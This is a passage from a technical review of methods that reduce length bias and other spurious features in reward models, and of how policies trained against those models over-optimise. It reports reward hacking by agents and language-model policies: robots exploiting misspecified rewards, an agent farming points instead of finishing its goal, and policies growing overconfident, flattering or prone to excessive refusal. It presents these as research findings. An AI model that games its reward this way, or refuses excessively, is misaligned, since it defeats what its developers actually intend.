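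Gupta and colleagues support the design with two theorems that prove less than they seem to. The first shows that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some true reward is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of them. But CARMO's final score is a single number for each prompt and response, so it is itself a fixed set of one criterion, and the theorem implies that some true reward is uncorrelated with it too. The second theorem shows that a model using only relevant features has a lower error than one that includes spurious features, but it assumes that CARMO uses only relevant features. It also defines a spurious feature as one with almost no correlation with the true reward. Length in the 80:20 data has a correlation of 0.6 with correctness, so it would count as relevant.

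Criteria written for each prompt address a real weakness of fixed lists, and they omit "uses bullet points" when bullet points are irrelevant. But they cannot ensure that bullet points don't affect the judge's score for "depth of analysis", and CARMO's headline results do not test this. Testing it would require reformatting an answer without changing its content and checking whether the depth score changes.

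### When the shortcut is on the list

All of this assumes the listed concepts are the right ones. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a case in which a listed concept was itself the shortcut. They put the bottleneck in the policy instead of the reward. Their agents, called SCoBots, play Atari games using only named properties of objects, such as position, and relations between objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these concepts, and an algorithm converts it into a decision tree that a person can read. On nine games, SCoBots scored at least as well as conventional agents that work directly from the screen.

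In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the agent largely ignored the ball and followed the opponent's paddle. The game makes that paddle track the ball, so their vertical positions are over 99% correlated. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, the SCoBots fell to the level of random play. So did the conventional agents, even though the usual maps of which pixels influence a network had highlighted the ball and both paddles.

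The bottleneck therefore did not prevent the shortcut, because the opponent's position looked like a legitimate entry on the list, but it made the shortcut easy to find and fix. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list and retrained the agent, which could then play with or without a visible opponent. The positive weight on sycophancy in *From Constitutions to Control* is the same problem in a reward model, and it has the same remedy. Deletion works in Pong because nothing else on the list can replace the opponent's paddle. A reward model without a verbosity score can still reward length through its scores for complexity, completeness and helpfulness, each of which tends to rise with length.

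In a second game, Kangaroo, the fault is in the game's score, and no choice of concepts for the policy can repair it. A mother kangaroo has to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. SCoBots trained on the game's own score stayed there punching monkeys. They finished the level only after Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey. The concepts made that reward easy to write, but someone first had to notice that a high-scoring agent was doing the wrong thing.

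## How do these methods compare with each other and with changing the data?

Every team tested its method with its own base models, datasets and cues, so the published gains cannot be used to rank the methods. The meaning of a gain also depends on what changed between training and test.

### What different tests can show

Some teams plant a cue in the training data, such as "Sure, here is the response:" before most chosen answers, and change how often it appears in the test data. They know the phrase has nothing to do with quality, so any effect it has on the score is an error. But a fixed phrase is easy to separate from an answer's content. A method that removes its effect may still fail on length or a confident tone, which tend to change with the content.

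Other tests reverse a natural correlation, for example by keeping only pairs in which the shorter answer won. These tests are closer to real use, but a model that simply prefers short answers would also do well on them, so their results mean little without accuracy on pairs in which the longer answer won. If a method removes the length bias without overcorrecting, the two accuracies should be roughly equal.

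A new benchmark changes the prompts, topics, writers and correlations at once, so a higher score may mean the model relies less on a spurious feature, or only that it has better features in general. In the 80:20 example, a more reliable correctness cue raised accuracy on the reversed data without changing the weight on length.

### Rewriting an answer twice

None of these tests directly measures how much the score depends on length. That would take two versions of an answer that differ in length and nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, have a language model write both versions and correct for its mistakes. Their target is the average treatment effect of an attribute on the reward $R$,

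$$\mathbb E\big[R(x,y(1))-R(x,y(0))\big]$$

where $y(1)$ is the response with the attribute and $y(0)$ is the same response without it.

However, language models change more than they are asked to. In one experiment, the team added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much beginning with a vowel affected the reward. The true effect should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. But when GPT-4o rewrote this version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero because neither contains typos.

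For a response that has the attribute, the estimate is therefore

$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ rewrites $y$ to remove the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ rewrites it to add the attribute. Responses without the attribute go through the same steps in the opposite order. As the team increased the number of typos, this estimate stayed near zero, while a single rewrite and a plain comparison of group averages both drifted away from it.

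The correction works if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward does not depend on the attribute. Length may violate the first condition, because a model drops content when it shortens an answer but may invent content when it lengthens one. The estimate can then mix the effect of length with the effect of the invented content. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of rewrites remains subjective.

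On several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. Long answers in ordinary data often differ in other ways that the models reward. Several papers, including ODIN and DIR, report correlations with length that are confounded in the same way.

### The label-based methods side by side

The table compares one result for each method with that of an ordinary model from the same experiment. SMORM has extra heads for several qualities, ODIN has a length head that it later discards, and DIR penalises information about a labelled cue.

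| Method | Labels beyond preferences | What changed in the test | Gain | Policy trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMORM | Five rated attributes | New benchmark | 6.8 points | Yes |
| ODIN | Length | Natural correlation reversed | 6.1 points | Yes |
| Bias fitting | Length | Natural correlation reversed | 8.8 points | Yes |
| Adversary of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | Annotator's objective | Natural correlation reversed | 3.0 points | No |
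| CausalRM | None | Frequency of a planted phrase | 11.4 points | Yes |
| DIR | Presence of the phrase | Frequency of a planted phrase | 6.5 points | Yes |
| Concept bottleneck for birds | 112 visual attributes | Planted backgrounds shuffled | 14.5 points | No |
| Bottleneck reward model with ten concepts | Ten qualities | Nothing | Not measured | No |

Each gain is a fair comparison within its own row, but few rows can be compared with each other. ODIN and bias fitting are an exception, since both were tested on the same data and base model. ODIN gained 2.6 points and bias fitting gained 8.8. CausalRM gained more points than DIR, but its ordinary model started at 59.2% accuracy and DIR's at 79.7%. CausalRM removed 28% of the ordinary model's errors and DIR removed 32%, though their tests placed the phrase differently. The best result in the table comes from a test on photographs, and the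 closest equivalent method for reward models has no test of this kind.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Instead of modifying the reward model, a developer can add training pairs that break the correlation. Lu and colleagues distinguish additions that weaken the influence of spurious features from those that strengthen the influence of intended ones.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) weakens the correlation between spurious features and preference labels without naming the features. For each prompt, it borrows four answers from two other randomly chosen prompts. It labels each of the prompt's own two answers as better than each borrowed one, which gives eight new pairs, and labels the borrowed answers as tied with each other, which gives six more. Borrowed answers are as likely to be long as on-topic ones, so if the longer answer wins 80% of the original pairs, it wins only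 about 53% of the non-tied pairs in the enlarged set.

The team started with 700,000 pairs and added only new pairs that an ordinary model predicted badly, bringing the total to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, with a gain of 14 points on hard chat and a loss of four on reasoning. The team then used each reward model to pick the best and worst of a policy's own answers, and trained the policy on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement learning step. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and answers became 29% shorter.

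A reward model can fit every label that RRM adds and still favour length, although Liu and colleagues argue that the enlarged dataset leaves no causal link from such surface features to the preference. Suppose the model gives a large bonus for being on topic and adds 0.4 points per hundred words to on-topic answers only. It would rank a prompt's own answers above the borrowed ones and treat the borrowed ones as equal, as the new labels require, but it would still favour longer answers in the original pairs. RRM's good results therefore depend on what networks tend to learn from the added pairs, which the labels do not determine. The ties contributed little, since the win rate without them was still 51.7%.

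### Rewriting the answers in the data

Bharadwaj and colleagues target a named spurious feature by labelling which responses contain it, rewriting rejected answers to include it, and training the model to prefer the original chosen answer. This substantially reduced the models' excess preference for all five features they tested, most of all for jargon and vagueness. However, in the 80:20 data, adding 60 pairs in which the long answer loses would exactly balance the wins, and adding more would teach the model to penalise length.

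*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces Crome, which specifies the intended features instead. A language model lists qualities that matter for the question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. These rewrites may also change the answer's length. Crome therefore adds pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question, so that neither answer is relevant and the pair is labelled a tie.

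The table compares three models trained on UltraFeedback from the same 9-billion-parameter base. Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, wrote Crome's additions. reWordBench changes existing test pairs in ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant comments.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Hard chat | Safety | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 63.4% | 76.1% | 60.0% |
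| RRM | 82.5% | 72.0% | 73.8% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 68.8% | 83.5% | 67.9% |

The last column offers a rare comparison of concept supervision and concept-free augmentation on the same controlled changes. RRM gains 4.7 points without naming any qualities, compared with Crome's 7.9. RRM does better than Crome on hard chat, while Crome's largest advantage is in safety. Crome also benefits from a second language model's knowledge of what makes an answer good, which RRM does not use.

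Srivastava and colleagues found that training pairs that differed in intended qualities worked less well alone than in any version that also included ties. Making the model more sensitive to quality did not make it insensitive enough to other features. When their model, Crome, and RRM each chose the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice on 45.5% of prompts and RRM's on 22.0%.

### Training on ties

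A tie trains the model to give two equally good answers the same score. If $m$ is the difference between their scores, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when one answer leads by two points. The two answers have the same intended qualities, so only spurious features can separate their scores, and training reduces the weights on those features.

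Suppose a developer adds 25 ties to the 100 pairs in the 80:20 data, each between a long and a short answer with the same reading on the correctness cue. The best weight on length falls from 1.39 to about 0.97, while the weight on the correctness cue falls only from 1.10 to about 1.01. The correctness cue then has the larger weight, and accuracy is 75% on both the original and the reversed data, the same as with reweighting. Nobody has to label length, as long as the tied answers happen to differ in it.

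*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies this in policies trained with DPO, whose response probabilities act as an implicit reward. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a small Llama model learned to recommend hotels from data in which irrelevant details, such as the street number, were almost perfectly correlated with which hotel was better. Trained on ordinary pairs alone, the model was 92% accurate when that correlation held and 64% accurate when it reversed. Adding 30% ties with large differences in the irrelevant details kept accuracy at 92% when the correlation held and raised it from 64% to 87% when the correlation reversed. Ties with small differences raised the latter only to 77%.

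A derivation in the newer paper shows that, under simplifying assumptions, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the score difference before training on ties. A tie with a difference of 2 therefore has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a difference of 0.5. Selecting ties by expected benefit reduced spurious reliance about as much as selecting them randomly, but with fewer ties.

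Because this rule favours large score differences, it will also pick out pairs wrongly labelled as ties, whose scores may differ widely because one answer really is better. The risk is small when someone creates the tie by a known edit that preserves quality, as Moya and colleagues do. It is larger when judges declare two independent answers equal, because a judge who likes long answers may rate a worse long answer equal to a better short one.

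### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, which uses the reward model to find its own errors. REFORM starts with a policy that usually writes good answers. At each step, it takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward, using an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with an undeservedly low score. To produce bad answers with undeservedly high scores, REFORM steers a policy trained on reversed preferences towards high rewards.

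The team made such variants for 5% of the training pairs, kept those the model ranked wrongly, and added them to the training set with the right labels. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this grew it from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, whereas RRM needed 340,296.

Pathmanathan and Huang then altered the test answers by padding them, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. On average, REFORM's accuracy fell less than that of RRM or an ordinary model, although it did slightly worse on capitals. On unaltered answers, REFORM was 0.6 points less accurate than the ordinary model on one dataset and 1.7 points less accurate on the other. With 512 test pairs, these differences could be due to chance. Policies optimised with REFORM through best-of-16, PPO and DPO were about as good as those optimised with the ordinary model, or slightly better.

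REFORM doesn't need a list of suspected features, but it can correct only the errors it finds and doesn't identify the feature behind them. It also assumes that a steered answer is still good. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this assumption with two strong language models, which may share some of the reward model's preferences.

### Removing a direction after training

Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model. For length, they collect correct solutions to school mathematics problems in a concise and a padded version. They average the internal representations of each group and take the difference between the averages, scaled to length one, as the direction $p$. They then remove that direction from every representation:

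$$h'=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

Because the reward is linear in $h$, this is the same as replacing the reward head $w$ with $w-(w^\top p)\,p$. The edit uses few labels and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. All the solutions used to compute $p$ are correct, so $p$ does not capture correctness merely because long answers are more often right.

The edit reduced length bias both in older models that favoured padding and in newer ones that penalised it. On RewardBench2, a newer benchmark, the older model's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the newer models, it rose from 0.27 to 0.31. Correcting that model's bias should raise the correlation, because the model penalised padding when correctness was held fixed, even though its scores correlated positively with length overall. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The edit's effect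 also carried over to best-of-n selection.

The same approach reduced a bias against hedged answers. Before the edit, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

When Fein and colleagues subtracted $p$ to reduce sycophancy, they could not lower agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also lowering agreement with right ones or causing other harm. If agreement and correctness partly share a direction in the representation, subtracting $p$ removes some of the reward for both. A similar overlap may explain the mixed results on stated confidence. The full edit strengthened the link between a preference for confident wording and actual correctness in one model, from 0.18 to 0.39, but weakened it in another, from 0.35 to 0.13.

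### Reasons as directions in robot learning

A stated reason can also limit which part of a representation affects the score. ReCouPLe, from Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, learns rewards for simulated robots from pairs of recorded movements and short explanations such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the task description and the reason into vectors $\tau$ and $\psi$, and a trainable network turns the movement into a vector $\phi$. The reward $\phi^\top\tau$ then splits into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

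$$r_{\parallel}=\frac{(\phi^\top\psi)(\psi^\top\tau)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2},\qquad r_{\perp}=\phi^\top\tau-r_{\parallel}$$

Training requires $r_\parallel$ to predict the preference by itself. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainder, $r_\perp$, toward the same value for both movements, so that it cannot explain the choice. A third term stops $r_\parallel$ from making up the whole reward.

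In the main test, a robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in some training tasks and always blue in others, and the test swaps the colours. One of the models compared predicts the reason as an auxiliary task but does not constrain the reward. Each cell gives accuracy on the picking task after the swap.

| Reward model | Two tasks, object positions as input | Two tasks, images as input | Four tasks, images as input |
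|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 60.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Auxiliary reason loss | 62.0% | 29.0% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 70.7% | 96.0% |

The two models that use reasons get the same explanations and the same reversed correlation, so comparing them gives direct evidence about how to use a concept label. The auxiliary loss can help a lot, but requiring the reward to follow the labelled direction helps more. When Hwang and colleagues removed the constraint on the remainder, average accuracy in the two-task test with object positions fell from 87% to 73%, close to the 71% for the model without reasons.

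Policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often after the swap. Accuracy on the picking task with object positions was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. But the reasons in this test were accurate by construction and named a single decisive feature, which is true of few explanations of why one essay is better than another.

### Labels and added data on the same test

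The RRM paper also reports results for policies trained with ODIN's reward in the same DPO setup. RRM's policy had a higher length-corrected win rate (52.5% against 48.3%), while ODIN's wrote shorter answers (1,559 characters against 1,723) and scored slightly higher on a test of two-turn conversations. RRM's pairs, built without length labels, therefore did about as well as ODIN's dedicated length head. Both tests are new benchmarks, though, so they do not isolate reliance on length.

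The most extensive comparison comes from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*. Their method learns, partly from controlled rewrites, which internal patterns track named attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, then edits the reward head much as Fein and colleagues do. They compared it with further training on either RRM's added pairs or pairs made from attribute rewrites. Across five reward models, average accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench rose from 52.5% to 56.7% with RRM, 54.5% with the rewrites and 60.8% with BiasReducer. On human preference pairs chosen because style and preference conflict, BiasReducer gained 18.0 points and RRM gained 4.8.

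Two features of this test favour BiasReducer. It chooses its edits after seeing the unlabelled test responses, which the other methods do not use. These two benchmarks also consist of pairs in which the more elaborate style loses, so overcorrection could still raise the benchmark score. This matters because BiasReducer picks the edit that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than a set amount. Results on pairs in which the more elaborate style wins would show how much of the gain comes from overcorrection.

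Changing the data can also help as much as labels do. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversary helped about as much as replacing some ordinary comparisons with unusual ones. The labels therefore save little unless such comparisons are rare or expensive to collect.

In these comparisons, labels help most when the developer knows which feature matters and the method uses that knowledge to restrict the score. RRM and REFORM can reduce reliance on features that nobody has named, which a length head cannot do. Ties and Crome's rewrites fall between the two approaches because both depend on judgements of quality, which can be biased in the same way as correctness labels.

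## What happens when a policy is trained against such a reward model?

Most of the tests so far scored existing responses. A policy in training generates its own, and the highest-scoring ones shape it. An error that hardly matters on a fixed dataset can then determine which responses are selected. Suppose one response in a thousand contains an oddity, such as an invented quotation, that earns it an undeserved top score. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs include such a response, so accuracy barely changes. But when best-of-n draws 1,000 candidates per prompt, 63% of prompts have at least one candidate with the oddity, and that candidate gets the top score every time.

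### Over-optimisation

Aouad and colleagues define over-optimisation as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies trained on its judgments had between 3 million and 3 billion. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

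$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method of optimisation, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then used it to predict results up to 60,000.

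Proxy reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but left the gold score there unchanged. It therefore acted like stopping the training early and did not make the reward any safer to optimise. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also explain why random noise cannot account for the fall in gold reward. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of gold reward, so the gold reward would keep rising. Since it fell, the proxies must have had another kind of error, such as rewarding a feature that starts to damage the answer when a policy takes it far enough.

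*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, for DPO and similar methods, win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but over-optimisation continued and may have become worse.

### Accurate rewards, failed robots

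The gap between test accuracy and policy quality can be very large. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to generate the preferences. They gave the reward models 52,326 comparisons and every feature needed to work out the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

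| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failed policy scored higher than the successful one under the learned reward, so poor policy training does not explain the failures. In feeding, the failed policy scored 277 and the successful one 124.

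The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because its reward model had learned to reward the speed of a joint, which is irrelevant to the goal. A spinning arm can reach speeds that were rare in the training data. When Tien and colleagues removed such irrelevant features from the input, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed. This is the best evidence here for the general aim of concept supervision, but they could remove precisely those features only because each was a separate input, and the length of a paragraph can't be removed this way.

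The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all training examples approached the mouth from the front, where a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth means a better position. The reward model learned to reward lower values without limit, so it gave even higher scores to the negative distances behind the head. The feature was relevant, but the reward model extrapolated it wrongly beyond the training data, so a concept bottleneck that allowed only relevant concepts would not have prevented this mistake.

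Across their experiments, Tien and colleagues found that validation error was not strongly related to how well the policy performed. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such failures with the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

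### How removing one feature moves another

Suppose a developer succeeds in removing length from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues use a simple model to show why the policy may then change in some other respect. Describe each response by a list of features $\phi$, such as length and stated confidence, measured relative to the starting model's averages. Assume that the starting model's responses have normally distributed features with covariance matrix $S$, and that the reward is linear, $r=g^\top\phi$. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives

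$$\pi^*(\phi)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\phi^\top S^{-1}\phi+\tfrac1\beta g^\top\phi\Big)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\big(\phi-\tfrac{Sg}{\beta}\big)^{\!\top} S^{-1}\big(\phi-\tfrac{Sg}{\beta}\big)\Big)$$

Completing the square in the last step shows that the optimised policy has the same covariance as the starting model, with its mean shifted by $Sg/\beta$.

Each entry of $Sg$ is the covariance between one feature and the reward among the starting model's responses. So a feature can shift even if it has no weight in the reward, as long as it tends to occur with something that raises the reward.

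Take $\beta=1$, a length weight of 0.8, unit variances, and a covariance of −0.5 between length and confidence, so that shorter answers tend to sound surer. The length weight contributes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

to the policy's mean. Removing that weight lowers mean length by 0.8 and raises mean confidence by 0.4, although the reward's weight on confidence has not changed.

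Whether the policy is now exploiting confidence depends on that unchanged weight. If the weight is zero, mean confidence rises from −0.4 back to 0, its level in the starting model, and the policy is not exploiting confidence. If the weight is 0.3, mean confidence rises from −0.1 to 0.3, because the correction removes the reward for length that had been offsetting a bias towards confident answers.

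The covariances depend on the starting model, so they must be measured for each one. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models write longer answers when they are unsure. They also analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers had, according to other users, behaved badly. Responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. Training a policy to write shorter answers could therefore make it more flattering. But when the same models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the writer, siding with the writer was not reliably associated with length.

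In the Gaussian model, every feature moves in a straight line as $\beta$ falls, so the true reward can only rise or only fall. The model therefore cannot reproduce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. It describes the direction in which optimisation first moves a policy, but not what happens when the policy reaches unusual responses.

### A length penalty and confident errors

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for bias substitution in a real language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward, and ran the training four times with each penalty.

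The factual recall test used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the policy answered in its own words while stating how confident it was. The check on general ability used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
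| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (area under the ROC curve) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, with no apparent harm to MMLU scores. But with the larger penalty, the policy answered far fewer open-ended questions correctly and claimed to be more certain. Training without a penalty caused none of this. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned an answer when a user asked whether it was sure, did not change significantly.

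The result shows that a correction can look successful on its target while the policy gets worse. It is less clear that the policy shifted from length to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from a fall in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty removes hedging, which reward models tend to score lower, but they did not measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after training.

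The larger penalty also made answers shorter than the starting model's, which in the Gaussian model corresponds to a negative length weight rather than a weight of zero. With a length weight of −0.8 and the same covariance of −0.5, confidence would rise 0.4 above its starting level even if the reward gave confidence no weight. The smaller penalty is closer to removing length from the reward, because it brought answers back to about their original length. Its effects on confidence and accuracy were in the same direction as the larger penalty's, but too small to distinguish from chance with four runs.

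Other evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Miao and colleagues used the same kind of penalty with three other language models. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

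### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction's effect by comparing two optimised policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward changed, and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the target changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
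|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A further label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies when the outcome depends on which dataset the developer used to fit the correction. For example, a length correction fitted to human judgments may fall in a different cell from one fitted to those of an AI judge.

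The right-hand column is broader than its names suggest because it counts a change in either direction. A correction that reduced both length and flattery would therefore be a "contaminated" success. The column also counts a feature that returns to its level in the starting model, as confidence did above when its weight was zero. To identify real exploitation, a developer would need to compare both optimised policies with the starting model and check the direction of the change.

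### Why fixed test data cannot tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove in their main theorem that four different outcomes can produce identical results on every score computed from a fixed set of responses. This holds however many features a score covers, and even if the true reward of every response is known.

The proof uses three features: length, confidence and correctness. The true reward is correctness, the proxy is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. The features are independent in the test data. Only the starting policy varies, through its covariances of length with confidence and with correctness. By the formula for the policy's mean, removing length changes mean confidence by $-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})/\beta$ and mean correctness by $-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{correctness})/\beta$.

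The table sets $\beta=1$. It reverses the sign of the original proof's covariance between length and confidence, so that confidence rises.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
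| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same test responses, the same two versions of the reward and the same true reward, so any score computed from them must also be the same in every row. Adding ten thousand examples or twenty features to the benchmark would not help, because it would still lack information about the policy that will be trained.

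The theorem depends on the test responses coming from a source other than the starting policy. If the developer samples them from the starting policy and knows $\beta$, weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives an estimate of what the optimised policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy often produces responses that the starting policy almost never produces. Most of the harm from over-optimisation occurs in this case.

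Rankings also don't capture the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all comparisons the same but has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a policy may get better or worse simply because the correction has weakened or strengthened the optimisation.

Benchmarks are still useful for ruling out bad reward models, although they can't establish that a correction worked. In a study that Lamparth and colleagues discuss, Wen and colleagues found that ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy quality under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO.

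### Two published corrections re-tested

Lamparth and colleagues tested two existing length corrections under best-of-n sampling. The first, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fits a smooth curve of reward against length over all responses and subtracts it. The second, from Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models chose among them.

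On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all answers were pooled. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The length-adjusted win rates below compare each corrected model's selections with the uncorrected model's, so 50% means no change.

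| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
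| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reversed the length preference of all three Skywork models. On school mathematics problems, it instead pushed the four newer models towards longer answers, and the Allen Institute model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Removing the direction worked better, improving the selections of four of the five models. The exception was the Allen Institute model, which selected worse answers even though the edit brought its within-prompt correlation with length close to zero. Measuring length correlation within prompts, which is the right comparison, was therefore not enough to detect the harm.

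These differences are mostly small, and the adjustment for length is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which just asking one model for longer or shorter answers moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%. They also used the calibration method's standard setting without tuning it for each reward model. The re-test did not track confidence or flattery, so we cannot tell from it whether the failures were overcorrections or substitutions.

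### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues applied their categories to 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, including ODIN, bias fitting, DIR, RRM, Crome and ArmoRM. In five works, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test above. Twelve others reported a better policy but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a trained policy.

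No work supplied the evidence needed to certify a successful mitigation, and none measured the optimised policy's confidence. RRM tracked only length, and Crome tracked length and refusals. But some of these methods may well work as intended, and the fact that twelve of them improved their policies is some reason to think so.

### Measurements that can separate the outcomes

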